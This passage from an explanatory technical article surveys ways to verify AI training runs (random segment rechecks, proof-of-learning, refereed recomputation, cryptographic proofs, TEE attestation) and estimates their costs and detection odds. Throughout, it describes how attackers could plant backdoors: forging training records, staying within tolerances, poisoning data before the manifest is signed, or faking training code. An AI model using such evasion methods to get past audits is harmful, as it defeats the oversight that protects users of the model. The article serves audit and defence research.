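4. The auditor reruns each half hour and compares the result with the checkpoint that the company committed to.

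Suppose an attacker altered 1% of the segments. One random choice has a 0.99 chance of missing them, so the chance that 300 choices all miss is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, and the auditor has about a 95% chance of choosing at least one altered segment. Checking 300 of the 4,320 segments takes about 7% of the work of the full run, or just over six days on the original cluster.

If the attacker altered only one segment, the auditor has the same 7% chance of choosing it.

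| Altered segments | Chance that checking 300 finds one | Share of the run to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 95% |
| 10 | 51% | About 26% |
| 43 (1%) | About 95% | About 7% |

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of check on three types of small neural network, checking ten segments of each run. When a dishonest trainer had faked 10% of the steps, between 31% and 47% of the runs passed, depending on the type of network, and none passed when half the steps were faked. The formula was roughly right, since it predicts pass rates of at most 35% and 0.1%, and most of the excess over 35% came from unlucky draws.

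The largest model tested had only about 500,000 parameters. The full procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model, mainly because the checker trained a separate reference model to look for suspicious statistics and to set the tolerance. Rerunning the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds.

#### What the calculation assumes

The 95% figure assumes that the auditor recognises every altered segment that the draw selects. The auditor can reject any difference between the two results if training is exactly reproducible, but otherwise has to allow some. Nguyen and colleagues measured that difference as a fraction of how far the weights moved during the segment. For their image classifier, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, and one segment that the trainer had partly faked passed with an error of 0.58. An attacker could also make changes small enough to stay within the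 tolerance and repeat them in many segments.

The auditor also needs the code, the data and the model checkpoints. The 300 starting checkpoints alone take up 3 petabytes, and comparing results within a tolerance requires the ending checkpoints too. Few companies would give all this to an outside auditor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests sending it to a data centre that both sides trust.

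The company must either store every checkpoint until the draw or let the auditor choose segments as the run proceeds. The second option saves space, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that a trainer who knows the auditor will check 300 segments, and has already seen 300 chosen, can tamper with the rest of the run undetected.

The auditor must also rerun the segments on trustworthy hardware. The company's own cluster would be convenient, but an intruder there could make every comparison report a match.

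Someone has to read the training code as well as rerun it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a "training" program that does no training and copies prepared weights out of its data. An auditor who reran it would get exactly the committed result.

### Proof-of-learning and forged records

Segment checking comes from *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which introduced a way for a model's owner to prove that they had trained it. The owner keeps checkpoints and a record of the data used between them, and a verifier reruns some of the training steps. The method was meant to expose a thief who had copied the finished model, on the theory that forging a training record would take as much work as training.

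*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) presents attacks that forge proofs under different verification settings, using a fraction of the computation earlier attacks needed. It concludes that nobody can design a provably robust version of proof-of-learning without a better theory of how training works. All seven researchers who proposed the method helped write the paper, which gives the objection extra weight.

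If forging a training history were easy, someone who had planted a backdoor could also invent a clean history that ends in the poisoned weights. In *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), verifiers rerun the segments where the weights changed most, so a forger knows where to be careful. Verifiers can easily avoid this weakness by choosing segments at random.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed two further checks. The trainer commits to the random seed in advance, which leaves less freedom to fabricate a training history. The verifier then tests whether each checkpoint has temporarily memorised the data it was supposedly just trained on. They report that their checks caught every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time. Donaghy and colleagues object that such statistical checks could still miss a backdoor, because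 an attacker can plant one with only a few examples.

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) describes a way to make cheating unprofitable for a trainer who wants to save money. This is reasonable when a customer pays someone else to train a model, but a government that wants a backdoor may not care about the cost.

### Two trainers and a referee

In refereed recomputation, two or more parties carry out the same run and a referee settles any disagreement. Arun and colleagues designed their version for a customer who can't afford to repeat the training. The result is correct if at least one trainer is honest, even if the customer doesn't know which one.

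Suppose the AI company and an outside laboratory both complete the 90-day run and get different final weights. They would find the cause in this order:

1. They compare the hashes of their checkpoints and find that the first difference is at number 2,731.
2. Each reruns the half hour before that checkpoint and records a hash after every training step, which identifies the first step where they disagree.
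3. Within that step, they compare hashes of the inputs and outputs of each operation, such as a single matrix multiplication.
4. The referee examines the first operation that differs. If the inputs match and the outputs don't, the referee repeats that operation and sees who is wrong.

The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources it takes to run the model, but the trainers need much more. In tests on a single NVIDIA A100 GPU, reproducible arithmetic added 67% to the computing needed to train a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and 126% to that needed to fine-tune one with 8 billion. Two trainers would therefore use about 3.3 times as much computing in total as one ordinary training run, or 4.5 times as much as one ordinary fine-tuning run. Open-1B later extended the same company's reproducible arithmetic to a cluster of 48 GPUs, with a higher overhead.

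The arrangement protects against a compromised training cluster for the same reason that independent rebuilding would have worked at SolarWinds. But both trainers receive the same data, so if that data is poisoned, they produce the same poisoned model and the referee has no disagreement to resolve.

### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof of training could remove the need for a second trainer. The company would publish commitments to its data and weights, along with a short proof that the declared procedure produced the weights from the data. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the verifier can check this without seeing the data or weights.

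Making the proof takes the most computation. Arun and colleagues estimate that it takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the calculation it proves. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an old image-recognition network. Even for VGG-11, proving as many steps as Open-1B was trained for would take 2.3 years at that speed. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), training is much harder to prove than the use of a finished model because it runs for so long, involves randomness and carries its state from one step to the next.

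Proofs are more practical for small models and small changes. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that a system called zkDL can prove each update of a network with 10 million parameters in under a second. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proves only fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Proving each step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds, depending on the number of added weights. A laptop could check the final proof for a whole fine-tuning run in about a fifth of a second.

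Liang and colleagues report results for much larger models, with up to 13 billion parameters, but their system proves how a model scored on a test, not how it was trained, despite the words "Proof of Training" in the paper's title. The company commits to a checkpoint, an auditor then chooses test questions, and the company proves the committed model's score. For the largest model, the proof takes about 131 seconds, a figure they added up from tests of its separate operations.

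Such a proof is still useful, because the company can't replace the model after seeing the questions. But an auditor who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger is unlikely to include it in the test. The system also proves the result for a lower-precision copy of the weights, so customers who run the original weights use a slightly different model from the one tested.

### Attestation from the training hardware

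A TEE could sign a statement about a training run, much as it does in an attestable build. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that on NVIDIA's recent hardware, the signed evidence covers the GPUs as well as the main processor. To link this evidence to the weights, the training software must also record the hashes of the data it reads and the checkpoints it writes.

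Hardware support has improved. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that NVIDIA's H100 didn't protect the GPU's own memory or the direct connections between GPUs, and that the following generation encrypts both. But a training run constantly moves data between GPUs, and encryption slows this down. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) studied this slowdown by emulating a protected group of GPUs, with models including GPT-2 and BERT, and identified the encrypted transfers as the bottleneck.

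An option with less overhead is to protect only part of the work. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) keeps the model's state, the random numbers and the weight updates in a TEE on an ordinary processor and sends the heavy calculations to an unprotected GPU. The TEE then repeats a random sample of those calculations. This resembles segment checking done during the run, and it can also miss a single altered calculation.

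Attestation is attractive because the outsider doesn't need to see the data or repeat any training. But the company whose honesty is in question usually controls the building where the hardware sits, which is when the physical attacks on attestation keys described earlier matter most.

### Largest tests so far

The table gives the largest model tested in the 2025 and 2026 work described above. Its first row is the modern form of proof-of-learning.

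| Method | What the outsider relies on | Largest model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random segment checks | An unpredictable draw and a tight tolerance | 0.5 million parameters | 1.5 to 2.3 times one retraining, including the reference run |
| Exact replay of single steps | RepOps and enough volunteers | 1.61 billion parameters | Training costs about 5 times as much, before hashing |
| Refereed recomputation | At least one honest trainer | 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning only | 126% extra for each trainer |
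| Cryptographic proof of full training updates | The proof system and the committed data | 10 million parameters | Under a second per update |
| TEE attestation | The chipmaker and whoever guards the hardware | GPT-2 and BERT, in an emulation | Encrypted transfers between GPUs are the bottleneck |

None of these is close to the example run in size. Open-1B's weights and training state take up about 16 gigabytes, roughly one six-hundredth of a 10-terabyte checkpoint.

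### Poisoned data in an accurate record

Supporters of partial checks argue that the checks don't need to catch everything to be useful. Without them, an intruder on the training cluster can alter as much of the run as they like. If an auditor will rerun 300 segments, the intruder has to achieve the same effect by altering very few segments, and still risks exposure.

The auditor can also choose some segments deliberately, such as the half hour that produced each checkpoint used for a restart. If the run restarted 60 times, the auditor would have to recompute 1.4% of it. With exact reproducibility, this would catch every replaced checkpoint that the run had loaded. A change made directly in the accelerators' memory could be in any segment, so only the random draw might find it.

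Critics reply that a careful attacker can add poisoned documents before the company signs its data manifest, without altering any segment. Every segment will then give the committed result when the auditor reruns it, so checking all 4,320 would find nothing wrong. Nguyen and colleagues caught every run with poisoned labels, but only because the checker used the clean data that the trainer had declared.

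The critics are right about this attack, and it doesn't require much access. Open-1B's training data contains 332 million documents, so 300 added documents would make up about one in a million. Donaghy and colleagues say their audit can detect backdoors from undisclosed data and accept that it doesn't remove biases. They go too far when they say that an auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present", because an auditor can't tell from the data alone what the model learned from it.

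An accurate record still helps investigators after such an attack, but outsiders can use it only if the data is public, as Open-1B's is. If the data is secret, outsiders have at most a hash and must rely on the company to search the data.

The value of random checks against other attackers depends on how much of the training run an attacker must alter to plant a lasting backdoor. If the attacker must alter 1% of the run, checking a random 7% of it is a serious obstacle. If altering one half hour near the end is enough, the attacker has a 93% chance of avoiding the check. Researchers could measure how much tampering is needed by planting harmless backdoors in models of increasing size and counting the segments they had to alter.

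A company can prepare for an audit without waiting for that answer. It can record the seed, the code version, the order of the data and a hash of each checkpoint. This takes little effort during the run, but nobody can reliably reconstruct these details afterwards.
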